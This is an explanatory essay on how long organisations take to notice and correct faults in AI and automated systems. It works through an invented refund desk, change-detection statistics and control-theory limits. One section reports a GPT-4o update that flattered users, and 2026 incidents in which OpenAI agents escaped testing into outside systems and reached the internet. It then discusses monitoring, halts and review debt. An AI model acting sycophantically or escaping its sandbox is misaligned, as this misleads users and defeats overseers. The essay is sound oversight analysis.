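A day saved at any stage prevents 600 errors, so the shop should look for the delays that are easiest to shorten. Putting new rules into effect within an hour would prevent fewer than 1,200 errors, under a tenth of the total. Letting the committee approve urgent changes by message could cut the decision lag from seven days to one, preventing 3,600 errors. Having the carrier warn the shop before changing its records could eliminate the recognition lag.

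If the managers can suspend refusals for one carrier on day 12, they can prevent the last 5,400 errors. A quicker committee would then mainly shorten the suspension. Shortening the recognition lag would be more useful, because the managers can't suspend the refusals until they discover a reason to.

If the shop can't suspend the rule and cares mainly about errors it can never put right, cutting seven days from the lag is enough. That brings the lag down to the repair time, so all 4,200 refusals that would have become permanent can still be corrected, provided staff reopen the old claims at once. The seven days can come from the decision lag, the recognition lag or both. Cutting more days would only get people their money sooner.

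These calculations assume that the faster change is correct. A hurried correction can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

### OpenAI's timelines

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is an example of a fast correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could see it was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

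OpenAI took only five days to withdraw the release, but it had advantages that the refund desk lacks. It had made the change itself, so it knew the date and was already watching for trouble. It also had a good earlier version to return to. The change that affected the shop happened at the carrier, and returning to last month's refund rule would not help because that is the rule that no longer works.

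The recognition lag also depends on when the count starts. It would be longer than three days if counted from the point before release when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the model.

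OpenAI withdrew the bad update within five days, but it was still changing the procedure that had let the update through. When it announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, staff were still testing fixes. On 2 May it said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI took far longer to recognise what was happening in 2026, when its agents got out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to 日本時事新聞's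 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident on 5 July and published its technical account on 26 August.

Measured from the first sighting to the audit, the recognition lag for this incident is two months. Ending the measurement at the sighting itself would give zero, and ending it at the alert would give one month, but neither fits the definition, because the people who saw those earlier signs did not know what they meant.

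A smaller incident shows how long it can take to stop an agent even after a prompt alert. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

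OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave the 35-second figure two months later, on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the system briefly stores each permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The stop acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

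| Case | Noticing or understanding | Stopping or withdrawing | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 3 days from the start of release | Old version back about 2 days later | Still under way on 2 May |
| Agent incident, May–July 2026 | About 2 months from the first signs | Staff decided on 27 June not to stop | Stricter requirements set out by 18 November |
| Agent online, 20 September 2026 | About 15 minutes to acknowledge the alert | About 2.5 hours after the alert | Extra blocking added during an 11-day pause |
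| Halt system, November 2026 | Not included | Within 35 seconds of the order | Not included |

A faster switch helps only in some cases, because understanding a problem takes months even when halting the agent takes seconds. If staff had ordered a stop that took 35 seconds as soon as they acknowledged the alert on 20 September, the agent would have been online for just under 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have passed before staff noticed the problem. On 27 June the same switch would have made no difference, because the people who could have asked for a stop thought none was necessary.

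### Time to build, time to check and review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two durations for each new generation of their most advanced systems. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The team must establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

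The paper deliberately uses the name "time to check" rather than "time to understand". A review ends when the team has worked through its list, but understanding may have no end, and a team can finish on time and still be wrong. Time to check therefore can't replace the recognition lag. The paper says companies should also record a different interval, from an important signal to an adequate assessment of it, and gives the two months between May and July 2026 as an example.

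Rosenbacke and colleagues are mainly concerned with *review debt*, which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before it has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and changes in ability found in the last one. They warn against turning the two clocks into a test that a company passes if it checks faster than it builds. A proper review may well take longer than training, and the point where the two times are equal has no special significance.

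Suppose one company builds a system in three months and needs four to check it. Despite the poor ratio, it has no review debt if it waits for the answers before taking the next step. Another company also builds in three months but finishes its review in two weeks, which is an excellent ratio. It has review debt because it starts training the next system with a serious question still open.

A company would therefore also announce in advance what it must finish before the next important step, such as particular tests or a review of serious incidents. The clocks would show that checking was under pressure, and this requirement would determine when the company had to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", and people would still have to judge whether a test was adequate or an incident serious.

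*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. Neither side of that gap has an agreed scale. Even if both did, a widening gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because the safeguards might have had ample margin. A gap that stayed the same might also have been unsafe from the start. Lags at least share a unit, but the same caution applies, since a growing revision lag does not make any error permanent while it stays shorter than the repair time.

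Companies could also manipulate the clocks by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it left out the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep both clocks, hold the raw logs and publish any change in how it counts. Until such a supervisor exists, a company would publish its own figures with their definitions and say that it had done the timing itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues also draw on theories of regulation and organisations, but admit that none of these shows that their proposals would work.

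The idea of review debt also applies to ordinary operations. Suppose the shop installs a new version of its agents every 30 days, each version raises four important questions, and staff answer three before the next version arrives. After 12 versions, 12 questions are still open, and the answer to one of them may explain why refusals for a single carrier have risen. Managers would learn more from a dated list of open questions than from any ratio, because they could see which questions had been open longer than the repair time.

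### What auditing, steering and live monitoring catch in time

Measuring the lags shows how late people act, but not which kind of supervision would help them act sooner. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, compares auditing an AI agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it in advance. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test AI agents on routine research tasks.

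One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the error only when they reviewed how it had reached the result.

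The refund desk has the opposite fault. Its agents follow the procedure correctly but get the wrong result, so an auditor would have to ask some customers whether their parcels arrived. An audit that checks both the method and the result can catch either fault, but only after the agents have acted.

How much damage remains by then depends on how often audits take place. With monthly audits, a shift just after an audit will go unexamined for 30 days, and the average wait is 15. If an audit takes three days and the shop can reopen claims for 14 days, audits have to start at least every 11 days to catch the earliest wrong refusals in time. Frequent audits take a lot of work when the records are long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

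People steer an agent before it starts, through instructions, limits and permissions. Steering can prevent even the first error, so there is no lag for failures that people foresee. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much to specify. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and other help. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more because it used more tokens.

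A fuller prompt for the refund desk might have explained what each carrier meant by "delivered". That would have prevented misunderstandings at first, but it would not have covered the pick-up points. Adding detail about carriers also gives the policy more statements that can become outdated when a carrier changes its practices.

Live monitoring offers the best chance of catching an unforeseen failure early, but people have to interpret a lot of changing information while the agent continues to act. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They recommend showing people a few important signs instead of everything the agent does.

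Their example is a graph of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs should move alternately, so a researcher can see at once that something is wrong if the two lines on the graph don't. But the graph still looks plausible after a subtler error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the video frame next to the correct one, in code that still runs.

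This is indirect evidence about live monitoring, because the laboratory's staff examined the results after their tests and did not watch the agents continuously as they worked. Passi and Singh did not measure how much sooner a good sign would lead someone to intervene. The laboratory also studies single tasks closely, which is very different from deciding 20,000 claims a day.

Even so, the graph suggests that the refund desk lacked an independent check. The researcher compares the agent's work with how flies walk, which is known independently of that work. Each day, the desk's managers could have phoned 20 customers whose parcels the carrier had marked as delivered and asked whether the parcels had arrived. A dashboard that showed only how many refusals matched the carrier's record would have shown a perfect match on all 21 days.

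## Detecting that conditions have changed

Phoning 20 customers a day would have given the refund desk evidence soon after the carrier's change, but someone would still have had to decide how many bad answers were too many. The desk gets 200 claims wrong on a normal day. A wrong refusal caused by the shift looks much like one of those 200, so only a rise in the error rate reveals the shift.

This is one reason why recognition is often the longest part of the revision lag. At the desk, it took 12 of the 21 days. Another reason is that recognition has no deadline. A pending decision is on a committee's agenda and a pending update is on an engineer's ticket, but managers have no such reminder of a shift they haven't heard about. To shorten the lag, an organisation has to know which evidence would reveal a shift and decide in advance how much of it should trigger an alarm.

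### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes the mix of cases changes while the right answer to each case stays the same. If the shop starts selling skis, its agents will get claims about broken bindings, which they have rarely handled before. Managers can spot this at once if they count claims by product, carrier and country, without knowing whether any decision was right.

Many such changes are harmless. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that methods which only look for unusual inputs raise false alarms when the new inputs do not worsen the model's performance. It favours tracking how much models disagree about the new cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same change in the data can come from a changed population or from a fault in how the organisation collects its data.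 Its method reproduces each possible cause on older cases with known answers to estimate how much it would worsen performance. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

In other shifts, the right answer for a given case changes. The carrier's new use of "delivered" was one of these, because the same claim with the same record now deserved a different decision. The desk might also have noticed more missing-parcel claims against that carrier, but the rise could equally have meant more fraud. Somebody had to find out where the parcels were to tell which it was.

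*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a program that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy suddenly dropped because the hospital had switched to new record-keeping software, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. If the people who make such a change don't announce it, the organisation has to check outcomes to detect it.

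Finally, people may come to want something different. Suppose the shop's board decides that customers who have been with the shop for ten years deserve the benefit of the doubt. The claims and parcels are the same as before, so an auditor who still scores decisions against the old standard will report the usual 1% of errors. The signs of this change are in what people say and do, including board minutes, court rulings, staff who keep overriding decisions that follow the rule, and customers who describe the rule accurately but still object to it.

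*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), the letter that the supplement accompanies, covers a similar problem. Medical bodies sometimes redefine a condition, as psychiatrists did when they created the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder, and a model that learned the old definition then gives answers that are no longer useful. The letter advises the committee that oversees a hospital's AI to keep in touch with the clinical committees and recheck a model whenever they change their criteria. Statistical tests can't replace that contact because they only count what someone has already defined as an error.

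### The cumulative-sum test

For shifts that do change the error rate, the standard tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. An older tool, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that this throws away the evidence in earlier observations, which matters most when the change is small. Page's test keeps a running score instead. At the refund desk it would work like this:

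1. Choose the normal error rate, 1%, and a rate that would deserve an alarm, say 4%.
2. For each decision checked, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the result is at the 4% rate than at the 1% rate. A wrong decision scores ln(0.04 ÷ 0.01) = +1.386. A right one scores ln(0.96 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0308.
3. Add the result to the running score. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
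4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

So one wrong decision outweighs 45 right ones. Before the shift, a typical hundred decisions contain one error and lower the score by 1.66, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the shift, a typical hundred contain four errors and raise the score by 2.59. Without the reset in step 3, a year of good results would push the score far below zero, and later errors would have to make up that whole deficit before triggering an alarm.

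A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of work on such tests, Page proposed judging them by the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detect a real change. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a change after observation 500 that is too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would have set off a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations lasts two months if they arrive daily, but only one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

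For a well-chosen threshold, the average delay is roughly

expected delay = ln(G) ÷ D

where G is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the information each observation carries about the shift. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the intuition: an alarm that seldom goes off by mistake needs ln(G) units of evidence, and each observation supplies D of them on average. At the refund desk,

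D = 0.04 × 1.386 − 0.96 × 0.0308 ≈ 0.026

The mathematician Gary Lorden later proved that, when false alarms are rare, no test with the same G can do noticeably better in the worst case. The formula is still approximate, and *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper limit on the delay that adds a correction, which comes to about 115 decisions for the refund desk.

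Real monitors can fall much further short of the theoretical best when they have no model of what an error looks like. Itkin studied programs that check a language model's output word by word for invented claims. In theory, a program could raise an alarm about 1.3 tokens after an invented claim begins. The best programs caught fewer than a third of the invented claims and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those.

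### How soon the refund desk could know

Suppose the shop immediately learned the right answer to every claim and accepted one false alarm a year. Then G is 20,000 × 365, or 7.3 million, and ln(G) is 15.8. Dividing by D gives about 610 decisions, which the agents make in 44 minutes. The shift would have caused about 18 extra errors by then.

The shop can't know that quickly whether a parcel arrived, so it has to pay people to find out. At five minutes a claim, two clerks can audit about 200 claims a day.

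| Claims the shop can check | False alarms accepted | Checks needed | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 a day, at once | One a year | 610 | 44 minutes |
| 200 a day | One a year | 432 | 2.2 days |
| 200 a day | One a month | 336 | 1.7 days |
| 400 a day | One a year | 459 | 1.1 days |
| 200 a day, with answers 30 days later | One a year | 432 | 32 days |

Accepting twelve times as many false alarms saves only half a day, because the formula uses the logarithm of G. Doubling the audits saves a full day. Neither change helps much if the right answer is known only after 30 days, for instance when the carrier finishes its own investigation. The alarm would then come on day 32, long after the managers had heard about the problem. By then, refusals from the first 18 days would be past the shop's 14-day limit for reopening claims.

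High volume speeds up detection only when people can see the outcomes. If the desk grew to 200,000 claims a day and saw every outcome immediately, the test would take five minutes instead of 44. If it still audited only 200 claims a day, the test would still take 2.2 days, and the extra errors in that time would rise from about 1,300 to about 13,000.

The shop can detect the change sooner from the same audits by grouping them by type of claim. Suppose 1,000 of the daily claims are about missing parcels from this carrier. Their error rate jumps from 1% to 61%, so auditing one of them gives over 80 times as much information about the change as auditing a claim picked at random from all claims. Each day's random sample of 200 includes about 10 of them. If the shop divided its claims into 20 such groups and tested each for a large rise in errors, it could keep to one false alarm a year overall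 and still expect to detect this shift in about half a day.

The recognition lag lasts until staff have traced an alarm to its cause. If the ordinary audit raised an alarm after 2.2 days and staff needed another day to trace it to the carrier, the lag would still fall from 12 days to 3.2. At 600 extra errors a day, that would prevent 5,280 errors.

These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the normal rate is steady, which may not hold in the week after Christmas. They also assume that the rate rises to 4%, the level the test is designed to detect. If it rose only to 2%, the score would still tend to fall, and the alarm would go off only after a run of bad results, which could take weeks to appear in the audits.

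### Monitoring for unexpected shifts

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a broader form of this problem. A monitor aimed at one expected change detects it faster than a general monitor would, but may miss other changes. The paper's program revises its guess about what has changed as documents arrive. Before each new document, it bets that some feature will be more common than it was in a reference set from before the change. Winning bets increase its stake, and a large enough stake sets off the alarm. If nothing has changed, no way of choosing bets should win on average, so the program can keep revising its guess without causing more false alarms. The mathematical guarantee is for large reference sets, but a set of 30 documents was enough in the paper's tests.

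One test raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. Among the monitors that weren't given the answer in advance, the fastest to detect the change used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and it soon settled on asking about ambience. A fixed monitor aimed at ambience from the start was slower because the sample text that defined its target was a poor match for real reviews.

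They also monitored the notes that an AI scribe drafted for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, where suppliers often update such products without telling anyone. They tested the monitors on a known update in the rheumatology department, and every monitor that could revise its guess detected it well before the fixed monitors did. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or cut irrelevant material, and many told the researchers that the notes had improved. The monitors detected the change, but people had to find out that it was welcome.

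The models that agents run on can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap check that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and records the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Hourly checks of 189 commercial services over four months found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 were in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The study had no independent record of when providers changed their models, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. A shop that rents its model could run this check hourly, but the check would not have detected the carrier's change to its records.

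The shortage of known answers is harder to overcome. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a few true answers with many supplied by a model. At the refund desk, a second AI system could judge all 20,000 decisions, and the clerks' 200 audits would show how often it was wrong. The shop could then correct the second system's totals. In the paper's case studies, one of which involved a language model, combining the two sources gave earlier and more accurate alarms than either source alone.

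The judge can also go out of date. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge rescore the same reference cases periodically to check whether it has changed. But old cases can't show whether the judge still works on new ones. For example, a judge that relied on the carrier's record would still have scored perfectly on last month's cases. People therefore have to review new cases as well.

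Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a fixed baseline of normal behaviour may be inadequate for agents that learn as they work. Xie also lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review and suspending one feature.

Practice lags behind this research. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. The US standards institute NIST held workshops on the subject in 2025. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists detecting drift among the unsolved problems and leaves open how often to check.

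### The Michigan sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores each patient from 0 to 100 on their chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the hospital sent an alert at 6 or above. Nurses, not a monitoring system, noticed the problem. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing the hospital's AI, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable".

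The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

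Their weekly figures suggest that a simple chart could have given an earlier warning. One week after the first case, total alerts were slightly down, at 911 a day against 921, because the hospitals were emptying. The share of patients with alerts had already risen from 9% to 11%, and it reached 15% a week later. Anyone watching the share could have seen the change a week or more before the Michigan pause, while the total would have hidden it at first. (These are combined figures for 24 hospitals, and Michigan's own may have moved differently.)

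The cause is less clear. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, say that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the same symptoms called for a different answer. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. In that case, the model might have been working as before on a different set of patients, and the alerts could have been correct but too many for staff to handle.

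The pandemic doesn't explain all of the model's faults either. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the algorithm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model did poorly in several outside evaluations, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025. A test that looks for change can't catch a model that was poor from the start, because the model's normal error rate is already too high.

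### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018 the property website Zillow began buying homes to resell, through a programme called Zillow Offers. In October 2021 it stopped buying for the rest of the year. Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reports that Zillow blamed the pause on a backlog of renovations caused by shortages of labour and supplies. About two weeks later, on 2 November, it announced it would close the programme. Michigan Public (2021) puts the third-quarter loss at about $304 million, after Zillow paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

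In Zillow's announcement (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated", and added that expanding the programme further would make earnings too volatile. The market had changed. US home prices had risen by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported on 2 November that the boom was slowing. A second Fortune (2021) report, a day later, cited Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, roughly the range where Zillow bought most, which showed that growth in the number sold had dropped from 48% in May to about 3%.

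Managers had also chosen how much money to risk on the forecasts. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032, so a forecasting error that would have cost little on a few hundred homes was expensive. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company had found prices too hard to predict six months or more ahead and thought the business would need too much capital. Barton's explanation therefore covers both a weak forecast and a business plan that depended on a strong one, but doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

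Zillow had a worse version of the refund desk's problem with 30-day answers, because it couldn't be sure it had overpaid for a house until it sold the house. Auditing more purchases would not have produced the sale prices any sooner. But the slowing market and Zillow's growing stock of unsold homes were earlier signs, and its managers could count the unsold homes on any day of the quarter.

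## Working out whether a late correction can contain a growing error

The carrier's change caused 600 extra wrong refusals a day at the refund desk, and that number stayed the same for as long as nobody acted. Other errors grow because they cause more errors of the same kind. For example, one customer may teach a trick to the next, or two programs may each copy a wrong figure from the other. An error of this kind grows in proportion to its size, so it has a *doubling time*, the time it takes to double if nobody corrects it. If the lag is too long compared with the doubling time, the error will keep growing even as people correct it.

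### Balancing a stick

Most people can balance a long stick upright on one hand. A shorter stick is harder, and a very short one is impossible. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) used this example in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* to show that engineers can calculate how much harder some processes are to control than others.

If all the weight is at the top, the lean of a stick of length L grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre stick, the rate is 3.1 per second, so the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds. For a 10-centimetre stick, it doubles every 0.07 seconds, but the person reacts no faster. Allowing for the time it takes to see, think and move, Stein estimates that people can correct reliably up to about two cycles a second. Balancing becomes much harder below about 46 centimetres, the length at which the lean doubles every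 0.15 seconds.

It is natural to hope that a cleverer technique would help. Stein explains why it wouldn't with a result from the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback shrinks disturbances at some frequencies and enlarges them at others. Let S(ω) be the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω. For a process with a single growth rate p, Bode's result is

∫ ln S(ω) dω = π·p

with the sum taken over all frequencies. For a process that would settle down by itself, the total is zero, so the improvements and the damage cancel out. For a growing error, the damage always outweighs the improvements, and by more when the error grows faster. Stein calls this fixed total "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt around but never get rid of it.

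A person balancing a stick has to fit all the amplification of disturbances below about 2 hertz. Even if they spread it as evenly as possible, they multiply disturbances in that range by about 2.2 with a one-metre stick, 3.2 with a 1.5-foot stick, and 12 with a 10-centimetre stick. With the 10-centimetre stick, the smallest slip makes it fall. This limit applies whatever method the designer uses, and Stein complains that the newer mathematical methods only hide it.

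Designers of the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, learned late that correction can be too slow to contain a growing error with the usual safety margins. At some flight speeds, the aircraft's nose tipped away from level as fast as a one-foot stick falls. Its frame and computers limited reliable correction to about 6 hertz. Several teams used advanced design methods, but none found a controller that met the margins. Stein shows from the rate of tipping and the correction limit alone that no such controller could exist. The aircraft needed a special exemption to fly.

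### The longest lag that can work

The same comparison of speeds applies to policies. Suppose a customer of the invented refund desk discovers a wording that makes the agents pay for parcels that did arrive, and shares it. Ten accounts use the trick on day 0, and the number doubles every 3 days. After the desk's usual revision lag of 21 days, the number has doubled seven times, to 1,280 accounts. If each account makes one false claim a day, the desk pays about 5,500 false claims before the revision, half of them in the last three days. Cutting the lag by three days would therefore halve the loss, whereas if errors arrived at a steady rate, each day cut would save the same amount.

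The simplest model of a delayed correction is

x′(t) = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x(t) is the size of the error now, and x′(t) is how fast it is changing. The growth rate p is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, or 0.231 per day for the trick. The lag is τ, so x(t − τ) is the size of the error when the information behind today's correction was current. The strength of the correction is k. If k is 0.3 per day, people remove an amount each day equal to 30% of the error they see.

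No value of k can bring the error under control unless p × τ is less than 1. To see why, suppose clerks close every account exactly τ days after it starts using the trick, which is the equation with k equal to p. Each account recruits p others a day while it stays open, so it recruits p × τ others in all. The trick dies out if that number is less than 1, because each generation is smaller than the last. If it is more than 1, the trick keeps spreading even though the clerks eventually catch everyone who uses it.

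A weaker correction does even worse. A stronger one can't make up for too long a lag, because clerks can't close accounts they haven't found. When someone is balancing a stick, a hard push based on the way it was leaning earlier sends it past upright, and it starts to fall the other way.

In terms of the doubling time, the limit is

longest workable lag = doubling time ÷ 0.693 ≈ 1.44 × doubling time

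With a doubling time of 3 days, the lag must be under 4.3 days to contain the growth. With a lag of 21 days, each account recruits nearly five others before the clerks close it. Closing every account at 21 days would lengthen the doubling time by 35 minutes.

The formula also works in reverse. A lag of 21 days can contain only errors that double more slowly than every 14.6 days. The table shows what the shop would gain by shortening its lag. (The last column uses a stricter rule that leaves a safety margin.)

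| Lag | Growth before the first correction, if the error doubles every 3 days | Doubling time must be longer than | Doubling time for a safe margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, as now | 128-fold | 14.6 days | 49 days |
| 9 days, with instant recognition | 8-fold | 6.2 days | 21 days |
| 4 days, with recognition and approval in a day each | 2.5-fold | 2.8 days | 9 days |
| 1 day | 1.3-fold | 0.7 days | 2.3 days |

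Even with a perfect alarm, the shop could not contain the trick, because it would still need nine days to agree on a new rule and install it. It would also have to speed up its committee, and even then it would barely stay within the limit.

This limit does not apply to errors that add up without growing, such as the wrong refusals after the carrier's change. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) prove that a gentle enough correction can work with any lag if the error only accumulates. More errors accumulate during a longer lag, but people can still catch up.

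### Safety margins and prediction

When the lag is close to the limit, the correction has to be almost exactly the right strength. With a lag of 3.9 days, which is 90% of the limit for the refund trick, k has to be between 1 and 1.17 times the growth rate. Nobody at the shop could measure the growth rate that precisely from a few dozen accounts. With a lag of 1.3 days, k can be anywhere from 1 to 4.6 times the growth rate, so a rough estimate would be enough.

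Engineers therefore aim well below the limit. In *Loop Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, Bernhardsson and Åström require p × τ to be below 0.3, so the lag must be shorter than about 0.43 doubling times. In their example of balancing a stick, a person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond needs a stick longer than half a metre, close to Stein's foot and a half. A camera-guided machine with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres. By the same rule, the shop would have to correct the refund trick within 1.3 days, and a 21-day lag would be safe only for errors that take at least about 49 days to double.

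The simple model assumes that people respond only to the last error they saw. They could also forecast the current size of the error, and sometimes they have to. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply to AI a method that safety engineers use to find hazards by looking for control failures. Their list of ways to lose control includes a controller that is too slow for the process it controls. If an AI system acts much faster than the people in charge can respond, they may have to act on predictions, which may be poor when the system is fast and complex. The list is meant to prompt safety staff examining a particular system, and it gives no figure for how good a prediction has to be.

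Control theory can supply one. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Requirements*, another set of slides, show that a lag forces any controller of the standard linear kind to be sensitive to mistakes in its model of the process. The sensitivity is at least e^(p × τ), which is simply the factor by which the error grows during the lag. The mistake that the controller can be sure of surviving shrinks to match:

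- With a lag of 1.3 days and a doubling time of 3 days, the model can be wrong by at most 74%.
- At 4.3 days, it can be wrong by at most 37%.
- At 21 days, it can be wrong by at most 0.8%.

Prediction is worth trying when the lag is a little too long, but it can't make up for a lag of seven doubling times. Suppose the refund desk's count is 21 days old and a forecaster assumes that the number of accounts using the trick doubles every 3 days. The forecaster then multiplies the count by 128 to estimate today's number, so missing one account in the old count makes the forecast 128 accounts too low. If the number really doubles every 2.8 days, the right multiplier is 181.

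Often people don't know the lag exactly either, because a committee may take three days one month and ten the next. Middleton and Miller show that if an error grows by itself, no single linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate an uncertain lag beyond a certain limit. Bernhardsson and Åström's slides on loop shaping put this limit at p × τ = 2, twice the limit in the simple model, because the controller can also respond to the trend. For a 3-day doubling time the limit is 8.7 days, still less than the nine days the shop needs after recognising a problem. Middleton and Miller add that the controller they use to approach this limit isn't practical. They also cite proofs that a controller whose settings vary over time can tolerate a lag of any length. But no controller can act on information it hasn't received, so the error would still grow 128-fold before the first correction.

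### The $23 million book

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that the sellers' prices depended on each other. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) repeats the multipliers that CNN took from Eisen's analysis. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just undercutting it. The other seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's.

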